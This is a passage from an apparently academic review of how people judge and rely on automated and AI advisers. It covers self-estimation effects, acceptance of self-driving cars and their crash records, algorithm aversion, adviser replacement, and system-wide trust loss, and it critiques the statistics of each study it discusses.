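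The same goes for the apparent effect on performance. After the tutorial, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overestimated themselves and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators came to feel superior to the AI, or lost confidence in it after seeing it make mistakes. That is possible, but both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as they would if the tutorial had done nothing. Neither group switched to the AI's answer significantly more or less often after the tutorial. Across all participants, accuracy and reliance on the AI in the second set did not differ significantly between those who had the tutorial and those who did not, by the researchers' strict threshold.

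Trust hardly changed either, averaging 2.996 out of 5 before the tutorial and 3.016 after it. It did not differ significantly between overestimators, underestimators and accurate participants. If contrast with an inflated self-estimate lowers trust, the overestimators should have trusted the AI less. But the expected difference would be at most about 0.2 points, which a study of this size could have missed.

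### How safe a driverless car has to be

Driving is the textbook case of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked whether this effect makes people demand too much of self-driving cars, using three preregistered studies with a total of 4,566 American participants.

In a nationally representative survey of 1,745 people, the median respondent estimated that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone else drove as they did. Half the sample also said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-hailing company. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer.

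Respondents could not rate themselves as worse than average on that scale, so 896 people in a further survey estimated what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, although an accurate median for all drivers would be 50%.

People who rated themselves as safer drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer too. In the larger survey, the odds of accepting a self-driving car at a given level of safety were between a tenth and a quarter as high among people who thought they drove more safely than that level. Lee and Moray's rule predicts this, since people don't become safer by handing control to a worse driver. Some of the link may only reflect how people use sliders, because someone who tends to give high numbers will give them on both questions.

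In the percentile survey, however, at the three higher safety levels that Shariff and colleagues examined, people who thought they drove more safely than the level had between a seventh and a fifth of other respondents' odds of accepting a human driver. Their odds of accepting a self-driving car were a little over half those of other respondents. People's opinions of their own driving were thus much more strongly related to the safety they required of human drivers than to the safety they required of self-driving cars.

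An experiment with 1,925 online workers tested whether lowering people's opinion of their own driving changes how much safety they require. Half of them read about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples. Everyone then rated their own driving and stated the minimum safety they would require of human drivers and of self-driving cars. Self-ratings averaged the 61st percentile among those who read about the effect and the 73rd among those who did not. Reading about it also lowered the safety that participants required of human drivers by about half a standard deviation. For self-driving cars, the change was under a tenth of a standard deviation and not significant (p = .16).

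The correction therefore lowered participants' self-ratings but didn't change the decision those ratings were supposed to determine. Some participants may have lowered their ratings out of politeness, having just read that people overrate themselves, but that can't explain why they then became more lenient towards human drivers. Because the sample was so large, the results are consistent with at most a small effect of self-ratings on what people demand of self-driving cars.

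Dislike of the machine itself had a larger effect. On average, participants in the experiment wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for this reluctance to use an algorithm that is as good as a person. It is separate from overrating oneself, because the respondent is a passenger in both cases. Not everyone shows it. In the percentile survey, 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car ranked at the very bottom for safety, while only one would have ridden with a human driver ranked there.

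The absolute levels deserve less weight than the differences. People take taxis without asking whether the driver is safer than two thirds of the population, so the stated minimum of 68% can't be their real minimum. Demands on self-driving cars may be inflated in the same way. The experiment also took place in May 2018, when nearly all participants had to imagine riding in one.

### Safety records and acceptance

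Driverless cars now have a safety record to compare with those demands. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

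These are the company's own calculations. They leave out freeways, and the human figure is adjusted upward for injury crashes nobody reported to the police. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer of all crashes serious enough for a person to report. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

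Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the benchmark. This 82% reduction is enough for people who want a car 75% safer than the average human driver, but not for those who want one 90% safer. The rate is also lower than drivers' claims about themselves would imply, since someone as safe as the median respondent claimed to be would have 34% of the average crash rate. On all reportable crashes, Waymo is about level with such a driver.

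The average is a poor standard for a careful driver, because it includes people who drive drunk or half asleep. Suppose a tenth of drivers account for half of all crashes and everyone drives the same distance. The other nine tenths then crash at 56% of the average rate, so most drivers can truthfully say they are safer than average. They can't all be in the top quarter, so the percentile question was the better test. Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about a third of the rate for these safer drivers.

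Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars fell over those years, even as their driving record improved. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose. This fits the idea that people compare a machine with themselves, since hardly anyone thinks they could drive a train better. But the evidence is limited because trains also differ from cars in running on rails.

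More recent polls show little movement. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey from May, found that 32% of Americans were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars and 61% were unenthusiastic. Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports that the market researcher J.D. Power found 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, but that confidence in it had not changed. But Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share of US drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it rose from 9% to 13% in a year. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) also reports that the public may be warming to the technology.

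Few people have any experience that could change their minds. Pew Research Center reported in 2026 that *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. Familiarity may help a little. In a survey described by InsideEVs, 56% of women in areas where Waymo operates worried more about the safety of driverless technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. But Waymo chose which cities to enter, and their residents may have been more open to the technology from the start.

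Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames the slow adoption of self-driving cars on the illusion that everyone is an above-average driver. Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, reports that 73% of more than 1,000 British drivers would trust their own judgement over the car's systems. But YouGov found that 78% of Americans would pick a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience. Neither choice involves their own driving, so the illusion can't be the main obstacle in that case.

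Safety may not be the main obstacle either. According to TechYes, the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report polled Americans on whether they would choose a "100 percent safe" robotaxi or a human-driven taxi. Only 12% chose the robotaxi, and 56% chose the human driver. When the robotaxi was $5 cheaper, 19% chose it and 48% chose the human driver. Respondents may not have believed the robotaxi was perfectly safe. If they did, no safety record will persuade those who chose the human driver, and neither will a more modest view of their own driving.

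### When using AI changes the self-estimate

The user in the opening example arrived with an inflated opinion of her own ability. Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that AI use can produce such an opinion through "metacognitive decoupling". In this process, AI improves what people produce faster than it improves what they understand. Because people judge themselves by what they produce, their self-estimates no longer match what they could do alone.

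Suppose someone gets 60% of cases right alone and 85% with an AI's help, but credits the 85% entirely to her own ability. She is now like the user in the opening example. If she loses that AI and someone offers her a different one that is right 75% of the time, she will turn it down and go back to getting 60% right.

Koch synthesizes other people's research and relies most on an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. In two preregistered studies with 246 and 452 people, participants solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, help from a language model raised scores about 3 points above a normal baseline, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

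Koch takes this as evidence that the gap between performance and self-estimate widens with AI. Participants using AI overestimated their scores by 4 points even though they performed better, but people overrate themselves without AI too, so the size of the error alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Participants were also estimating a score that they had achieved with help. They may have overrated the model's contribution rather than their own, which would lead them to use AI too much instead of too little.

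Fernandes and colleagues also found that AI flattened or removed the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves most. The result was different in He and colleagues' study of logic problems, where participants also had AI advice. In the lowest-scoring quarter, 73% overestimated their score, compared with 11% in the highest-scoring quarter. This is probably partly because many of the weak performers refused the advice, so their scores stayed low. When everyone accepts the AI's answers, scores are closer together, which leaves less room for overestimation to vary with score.

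An experiment by Li and colleagues gives more direct evidence that AI can change a self-estimate. As Koch describes it, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, and the change persisted after the AI was gone. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but did not remove it. This is assimilation, with the AI as the standard and the user as the one being judged. An aid that expresses high confidence may therefore be held to a higher standard, because its users become more confident in themselves too.

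In the event-planning study by Colombatto and colleagues, AI advice brought confident and unconfident people closer together, which is consistent with a pull towards a common level. Whether AI inflates self-estimates should then depend on how high they are to begin with and how confident the AI sounds.

Long answers seem to affect how people judge the system rather than how they judge themselves. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that people may also mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. This suggestion is plausible, but the experimental result, as Koch reports it, concerns confidence in the model.

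People's actual ability can also change. Bastani and colleagues gave 994 students access to tutoring systems built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Students with a basic version did 48% better than the control group in practice sessions but 17% worse on later tests without it. A version designed to protect learning raised practice performance by 127% and largely avoided the harm to later test results.

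A loss like that can turn an accurate self-estimate into an inflated one without any change in confidence. A student who gets 60% of problems right, and knows it, is correct to reject an aid that gets 55% right. If her ability drops by 17%, she gets about 50% right. Unless she notices the drop, she will keep rejecting the aid and get about 5 fewer problems right per hundred than she would by using it.

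## Comparing an automated system with another person

People also judge automated systems against other people, sometimes against someone advising on the same case. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) gives the example of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane that were on course to collide in 2002. The planes' automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended. The second ignored the system and followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the planes collided.

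When another person is present, users can compare that person's record with the system's. Usually nobody else is there, and people compare the system with what they expect of machines or of people in general. These expectations can affect trust before the system has done anything, and they may be wrong about machines, people or both.

### The perfect automation schema

The best-known claim about these expectations is that people think machines are nearly perfect but know that humans make mistakes. The idea goes back to 2002 experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, and Madhavan and Wiegmann developed it in 2007 under the name "perfect automation schema". It is meant to explain why people trust automated advice more than human advice at first, but lose trust in it faster after an error. In *Mortal Versus Machine*, a 2018 dissertation on human and automated advice, Prahl notes that the early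 preference can be brief. In one of Madhavan and Wiegmann's experiments, it appeared only in the first 25 of 200 trials.

Here, the comparison standard is what people expect. Suppose they expect 95 from a machine and 80 from a person, and k in the contrast formula is 0.2. If both deserve a rating of 85, people will rate the machine 0.2 × (95 − 80) = 3 points lower than the person. Before people have seen an error, they have only their expectation to go on, so it raises their judgement of the machine. The schema therefore predicts assimilation at first and contrast after a failure.

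A harsher reaction to a machine's error could also be sensible. People may assume that a program will repeat its mistake in similar cases, while a person can notice the mistake and adjust. If so, one error by the program is evidence of many more to come. This reasoning suits a fixed program better than a chatbot that can answer the same question differently each time. Some machine errors also look bad because people find the task easy, not because they expect the machine to be perfect.

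Researchers have since turned the schema into a questionnaire with two parts. One measures high expectations of automation, and the other measures the "all-or-none" belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the two parts were weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after errors. In three other studies, including one about F-16 pilots and a system that stops their aircraft from hitting the ground, high expectations were associated with higher trust.

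A simple contrast account does not easily explain these correlations, because it predicts that the people who expected the most would be the most disappointed. The correlations fit the idea that some people treat a single error as proof that the system is broken.

### Three experiments that found the reverse

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin tested the schema in three preregistered experiments, with 823 people in the final samples. Participants assessed loan applications, estimated the share of suspicious tissue in simulated X-rays, or estimated the amount of reactive material in containers at a chemical plant. Each participant had one adviser, which the researchers described as an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. They told everyone that the adviser was more than 90% reliable.

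Participants made ten decisions with the adviser's help. For half of them, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to have such an adviser alone judge them. (In the chemical plant experiment, they had to imagine living near the place where the containers would end up.)

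| Task | Rating | Colleague | AI | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Trust | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-rays | Trust | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical plant | Trust | 79 | 67 | 67 |
| Loans | Willingness to be judged | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| X-rays | Willingness to be judged | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Chemical plant | Willingness to be judged | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Participants trusted the colleague more than either machine in all three tasks. The researchers call this an "imperfect automation schema". The preference reversed when participants imagined being judged, although only the conventional system rated significantly higher than the colleague in the X-ray task, and only the AI did in the chemical plant task. The researchers suggest that people who are being judged care more about consistency and freedom from personal bias. All the averages were below the middle of the scale, so participants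 were choosing the least bad option.

The experiments are better evidence about the level of trust than about forgiveness. The obvious error lowered trust, but no more for the machines than for the colleague, which seems to contradict the schema. However, judging by the test results, trust ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, so each experiment could reliably detect a difference in forgiveness only if it was about 15 points or more. In the loan task, trust fell by only about 4 points after the error, so a machine could have lost twice as much trust as a colleague without the experiment detecting it.

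The colleague's expertise probably explains part of the preference. Earlier studies often compared an aid with a non-expert human, and Prahl cites research in which people trusted expert humans more than expert systems. The Berlin researchers also told participants how reliable the adviser was, so participants had less reason to expect different things from people and machines.

Higher trust in the colleague didn't necessarily mean more reliance. In the loan task, participants followed all three advisers about equally closely. The results show a preference for a human expert, but not whether contrast or assimilation caused it, because the study didn't raise or lower participants' expectations.

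### When one adviser replaces another

Prahl studied what happens when people get a new adviser halfway through a task. In one experiment, 308 Americans made 20 forecasts for a hospital, such as what share of next month's latex gloves should be in small sizes. For each one, they made a forecast, saw the adviser's, revised their own and then learned how far off both had been. The adviser was either a program or an experienced doctor. After ten forecasts, a new adviser of the same type or the other type took over.

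The experiment's software generated the advice from each participant's own forecast, so that it was always better or worse by a fixed percentage. Everyone therefore had an equally accurate adviser, whatever its name. The second adviser gave helpful advice on the first five forecasts and harmful advice on the sixth and eighth. Prahl measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

use of advice = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

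For example, someone who forecasts 50, sees advice of 60 and changes her forecast to 55 has a score of 0.5. The next table compares use of advice on the seventh forecast, right after the first bad advice, with average use on the six forecasts before it.

| New adviser | Previous adviser | Fall in use after bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 0.11 |
| Program | Human | 0.27 |
| Human | Human | 0.20 |
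| Human | Program | 0.08 |

As expected from a contrast effect, participants punished the program's mistake more if their previous adviser had been human (p = .007), and the human's mistake less if their previous adviser had been a program (p = .049).

But participants also used the program more before its mistake when it had replaced a human. Prahl's averages imply that use of that program fell from about 0.61 to 0.33, while use of a program that had replaced another program fell from about 0.52 to 0.40. More than half of the extra fall therefore comes from the higher starting point.

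The starting point has two possible explanations. The program may have looked better beside the human it replaced, which would be contrast. Or people may have judged the second program more harshly because the first had also given some bad advice, which would be assimilation. Prahl acknowledges that the data can't rule out this kind of explanation. No group kept the same adviser for all 20 forecasts, so nobody knows how use would have changed without a replacement.

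Participants' ratings of the advice don't show a contrast effect. When a program replaced their first adviser, they rated its advice lower than the first adviser's by nearly the same amount whether that adviser was a human (0.21 points) or another program (0.19 points).

Another experiment in the dissertation added a task with higher stakes, in which 367 people made forecasts for a humanitarian agency. They decided, for instance, how to split a food shipment between two refugee camps, and they received feedback on how many deaths their errors had caused. The comparison group doing hospital forecasts seems to be the same 308 people, so the two experiments are not independent. In the humanitarian task, ratings of the adviser's expertise fell by 0.44 points when a program replaced a human and rose by 0.04 when a human replaced a program. Ratings of the advice's usefulness fell by 0.32 and rose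 by 0.06 in the same two cases.

Prahl and Van Swol report in *Out with the humans, in with the machines?* (2021) that people's views of human and machine advisers differed most when a machine replaced a human. Participants in that situation also had more negative emotions and blamed the adviser more for mistakes.

Either a contrast effect or a general preference for human advisers could produce these results. People who think doctors are better advisers than programs will give a lower rating after switching from a doctor to a program, even if the doctor has no effect on how they see the program. Participants who had met only one adviser rated the human as more expert and more useful than the program. The drop in ratings after a switch would have to be larger than this gap to show contrast, but Prahl's tests did not compare the two.

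Although people viewed the program more harshly, their average use of the advice across the last ten forecasts didn't depend significantly on which type of adviser had come before. The best evidence for contrast in these experiments is therefore the reaction to one piece of bad advice, and spillover from one program to the next may account for some of that reaction.

### Two advisers at once

People can compare two advisers case by case when both are present, whereas after a replacement they have to compare the new adviser with their memory of the old one. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both. Among those who did use advice, people who liked the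 automation more than the human relied on it relatively more in the first half of the task but not in the second.

When the automated adviser and the human adviser disagree, the user can be right to ignore both, even though this looks like disuse. In a task with two possible answers, the user's first answer then always matches one adviser's. If the advisers are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, their opinions cancel out and the user should keep her own answer.

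She should side with a lone adviser only if it is much better than the other. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, a human adviser 70% and the user 65%. When the aid contradicts the other two, the chance that the aid is right is

(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.35) / (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.65) = 0.675

The user should then follow the aid, even though it is outvoted two to one. People who simply count votes would waste a good aid. The experiment by Merritt and colleagues shows neither contrast nor assimilation, because it related reliance to what people liked and trusted but did not vary how good either adviser was.

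A mine-detection study at Dalhousie University came closer to a test, because it changed the automated adviser and kept the human one the same. Fifty students looked for mines in 340 sonar images of the seabed with advice from an automated aid and a supposed human teammate, whose answers came from the computer. The aid was wrong on about 31% of trials in both groups, but its errors were mostly false alarms in one group and mostly missed mines in the other. The teammate was wrong on 27% of trials, with equal numbers of false alarms and missed mines.

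The type of error had no significant effect on trust in the aid, which fell over time in both groups. But students trusted the teammate more when the aid tended to miss mines (p = .049), and only those students became more confident in themselves. The researchers suggest that students noticed the teammate finding mines that the aid had missed, which would be a contrast effect in the human's favor.

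The evidence is weak. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold, and the gap in trust between the groups did not grow significantly during the task, although it should have if it came from watching the advisers. Students also received no feedback during the main task, so they couldn't be sure who had been right. They may have assumed that a marked area contained a mine, in which case an aid that raised many false alarms would have seemed to be finding many mines.

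Pearson and colleagues asked 126 students to choose a safe route for a military convoy through a hostile city when a computer map favoured one route and a human intelligence officer recommended another. Students who saw the task as riskier trusted the officer more, while those who found it more demanding trusted the map less. Both results are correlations between ratings that students gave after the task. They show neither contrast nor assimilation, because every student saw the same map and officer.

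### How people look beside machines

The mine-detection study suggests that a machine can change how people judge a human. In 2023, Horton, White and Iyengar found such an effect with art in six experiments with nearly 3,000 participants. People valued art less when its label said that an AI had made it, even when they couldn't tell it from human work. They also thought pictures labelled as human-made were more creative when they compared them with pictures labelled as AI-made.

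The second finding is a contrast effect, with AI art as the comparison standard. It follows from the formula if people place AI art below the neutral point, because the human artist then gains from the comparison. The formula also implies that the artist would lose from the comparison if people came to admire pictures labelled as AI-made.

Similarly, in Prahl's forecasting experiment, human advisers lost less influence after giving bad advice if they had replaced a program. When an organisation introduces an imperfect system, its staff may therefore think better of their colleagues, even though those colleagues are no more accurate than before.

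### Distrust of people and reliance on AI

If a person can look better beside a weak machine, a machine should look better to someone with a low opinion of people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose a version of this idea called "deferred trust", in which distrust of people leads someone to rely on AI instead. They gave 55 Colombian undergraduates 30 situations, ranging from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge, and asked them to choose a guide for each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

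Students chose the adult 35% of the time, the chatbot 28% and a peer 25%. In three situations where the chatbot was the favourite, students who had reported less trust in people were more likely to choose it. However, the models predicted choices only weakly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study is correlational and exploratory, and its results don't fully support its title. Students had to choose one of five guides, so a student who distrusted adults, peers and priests had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left. She could choose the chatbot without trusting it any more than her classmates did. A contrast effect would mean that her low opinion of people raised her opinion of the chatbot. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning students to read about a good or a bad human adviser and then asking them all to estimate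 the same chatbot's accuracy.

People may also rely on AI while trusting humans more. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students were openly sceptical of AI and considered teaching assistants and instructors more credible. They still used AI because it was private and available at any hour. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". They avoided asking teaching assistants and instructors because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance.

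This fits the earlier amendment to Lee and Moray's rule, which subtracts the drawbacks of using an aid from its advantage. Suppose a student trusts her instructor at 90 and a chatbot at 65. If the embarrassment of asking the instructor outweighs that 25-point difference, she will ask the chatbot. Trusting the instructor more would lead her to ask the instructor only if the added trust outweighed the embarrassment. Eight qualitative interviews can show that some students think this way but not how common it is, and the students' accounts of their reliance may not match what they did. The interviews show neither contrast nor assimilation.

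### Judging one adviser or choosing between two

People's ranking of two things can reverse depending on whether they see them together or separately. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered, on average, $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

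The reversal happens because some qualities are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see both dictionaries can compare the number of entries in each.

An adviser's accuracy is hard to judge on its own, like the number of entries in a dictionary, while a glaring mistake is as easy to notice as a torn cover. Someone who sees only a program that is right 85% of the time may not know whether that is good, but she will notice when it recommends a loan for a penniless applicant. If she also sees that the human alternative is right 75% of the time, she has a reason to prefer the program. This suggests that people will rate accurate machines that make conspicuous mistakes lower when judging them separately than when comparing them directly with a person.

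This could help explain why some researchers report algorithm aversion and others report algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic advice. In the Berlin experiments, participants judged one adviser at a time and trusted the human more. In an experiment described in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose between a human and an algorithm that they knew were equally accurate, and 66% delegated the decision to the algorithm. That share rose by 7 percentage points when participants could adjust the algorithm's recommendation.

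However, the two best-known papers on the subject do not fit this explanation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, had participants choose directly between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Participants who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

In their 2019 report of algorithm appreciation, Logg, Minson and Moore found that participants gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice, whether the two appeared together or separately.

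A better way to distinguish these two papers is by whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the 2015 experiments lost confidence in the algorithm after seeing its mistakes, while those in the 2019 experiments received advice without first seeing the adviser's errors. Prahl's results also fit this distinction. In the first three forecasts after the adviser changed type, participants used a new program more than a new human adviser (0.54 against 0.44), but bad advice then reduced their use of the program more.

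People's preferences also depend on whom the algorithm is compared with. Algorithm appreciation weakened in the 2019 experiments when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. The Berlin participants compared a machine with an experienced colleague, which is a higher standard than an unknown member of the public. Researchers who find opposite preferences may have compared algorithms with different people.

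Findings conflict partly because studies measure different things. People's stated views of an adviser may not match how they use its advice, as in the 2002 experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues. The Berlin participants trusted the colleague more but did not follow his advice more closely in the loan task. Measuring only trust could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring only reliance, even with the same people.

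Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation for why some participants rejected the algorithm even though they had seen it outperform the human. They propose that people have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error", so the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one feels larger than the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. People would therefore prefer whichever adviser has the best chance of being almost exactly right.

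Suppose a program's forecasts are always off by 5 units, while a person's are exactly right half the time and off by 14 the other half. The person's average error is 7, so the program is more accurate on average. But if people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the program causes an average of 2.24 units of displeasure per forecast and the person only 1.87. Someone who knew both records perfectly and didn't expect machines to be flawless could therefore still choose the person.

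That choice is a mistake if every unit of error does the same harm, as is roughly true when a hospital orders too many gloves, but it is sensible if only an exact answer is useful, as when guessing the combination of a safe.

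## Comparing one automated system with another

A user who has given up on one program can try another instead of turning to a person, and she then judges the second against the first. If the first was bad, contrast would make the second look better than it is, while spillover would lower her trust in it.

Suppose a new chatbot deserves a rating of 80 and the old one deserved 40. With a neutral point of 70, the contrast formula from the first section gives the new chatbot a rating of 86 under contrast (k = 0.2) and 74 under spillover (k = −0.2).

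Some spillover is sensible, because systems of the same kind often share strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that all chatbots are right 90% of the time or that all are right 60% of the time, so she expects 75% from any of them. When the first chatbot makes a mistake, the chance that chatbots are the better kind falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

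She should now expect the second chatbot to be right 66% of the time, although she has never used it. But if she had already seen it get 18 of 20 answers right, the first chatbot's mistake should lower her estimate only from 89.7% to 88.8%. Spillover is therefore a bias only when it is larger than the systems' similarities justify, and it should shrink as people gain experience with the second system.

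### Experiments designed to find contrast

Rice, Trafimow and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior*, showed people positive or negative images before measuring their trust. In the first experiment, the images changed how much participants said they trusted others. In the second, the images also changed participants' behavior for an extended period. In the third, the images had no effect on a visual search task that did not involve trust in automation, so their effect on trust was probably not just a change in how careful people were.

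Descriptions of the images differ. Rice and colleagues write of images and of trust in "others", whereas Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin describe the same work as showing "positive or negative exemplars of automation" that affected trust in a decision aid and use of it. If the images showed good and bad machines, the study directly tested one system against another. If they showed anything else, it was closer to the priming research that came under heavy criticism after 2011. The title indicates a contrast effect, which would mean that negative images raised trust, but the finding that images changed trust, with no direction given, would fit assimilation equally well.

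In their second study, Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin compared two real decision aids. They used the same beer-retailing game as before, with 91 new students. One group worked with the hard two-step algorithm in the first session and received a simple one for the second. Another group had no help in the first session and then received the simple algorithm, while a third never received any. After four days without orders, the simple algorithm needed only one calculation:

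order = average of the last three days' demand, rounded up

Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin expected students who had struggled with the hard algorithm to welcome the simple one. The table shows how far each group's orders in the second session were from the simple algorithm's.

| Group | Students | Average deviation in units (SD) | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard algorithm, then simple | 31 | 13.5 (32.3) | 29.8 |
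| Simple algorithm only | 35 | 4.4 (5.6) | 29.8 |
| No algorithm | 25 | 19.3 (28.4) | 39.6 |

The students who had used the hard algorithm stayed further from the simple one than the other group that received it. Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin conclude that the earlier experience reduced reliance, but the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .13) and could come from very few people. If everyone else in the first group had deviated by 4.4 units, two or three students who were 100 to 150 units off per day would account for both the average and the very large standard deviation.

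Yuviler-Gavish and Naseraldin explain the result by the sunk cost effect, which is the tendency to persist with something because one has already invested in it. On this view, students had put so much work into the hard algorithm that they wouldn't give it up. In support, they report that these students' orders were 15.8 units from the hard algorithm's, compared with 35.8 for students who never had an algorithm. (They print a p-value of .06 for this comparison and call it significant. Their test statistic implies about .015, so the p-value is probably a slip.)

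That comparison is weak evidence that the students were still using the hard algorithm. Both algorithms follow recent demand, so a student who follows either one will usually place orders closer to the other's than a student with no method would. The group's orders were slightly closer to the simple algorithm's than to the hard one's. A better comparison would be with the students who had only seen the simple algorithm.

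Even a clear result would have been evidence about effort more than trust. The hard algorithm was tedious but worked, with an expected daily cost of 32.6 against 29.0 for the simple one. Students who switched had therefore not been let down by a bad system, and contrast should help a new system most when the previous one was bad.

### Several aids side by side

Many machines contain several automated aids, and one can fail while the rest keep working. A user has component-specific trust if she loses trust only in the aid that failed, and system-wide trust if she also loses some trust in the others. Lee and Moray's operators mostly showed component-specific trust. When one of the pasteurisation plant's three controllers failed, their trust in it could drop without affecting their trust in the other two.

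Later experiments with simulated aircraft gauges found the opposite. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges, each with its own aid, while steering a simulated drone. In their closely related *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), an unreliable aid lowered trust in a perfectly reliable one beside it.

With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system, so participants had some reason to treat the whole system as faulty. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments in which the faulty aid was a smaller share of the system. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, with one imperfect aid and three perfect ones, and removed the steering task. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges,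 with one aid that was right 70% of the time. Trust in the reliable aids still fell in both experiments. In the eight-gauge experiment, it fell more when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed problems.

Rice and colleagues then tested the idea using imagined scenarios. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mishap, and to rate their trust in five devices, including the autopilot, the landing gear and the video screen in the seat. Another 120 imagined a rental car with or without a faulty low-fuel light. Trust was lower after a failure in both scenarios. Of about a dozen personal characteristics, only how negatively people felt about failing automation predicted how far their trust in the other devices fell.

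The main statistical test in each scenario averaged trust across all five devices, including the broken one, so a steep fall in trust in that device alone could have made the result significant. A wider loss of trust could also be reasonable. A passenger who learns that the oxygen masks are faulty has some reason to wonder how well the airline maintains its planes, and the scenario includes no evidence that the landing gear is fine.

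In the gauge experiments, by contrast, the reliable aids were reliable, and participants could see them work. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, report that system-wide trust can slow people's responses, worsen their performance and make them check reliable aids unnecessarily. System-wide trust has also been hard to prevent. In a 2016 experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, separate feedback on each aid helped participants tell the aids apart but did not stop one bad aid from lowering trust in the rest. In another, from 2018, participants worked with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust in one drone still affected trust in the others, perhaps because they were all the same kind of machine.

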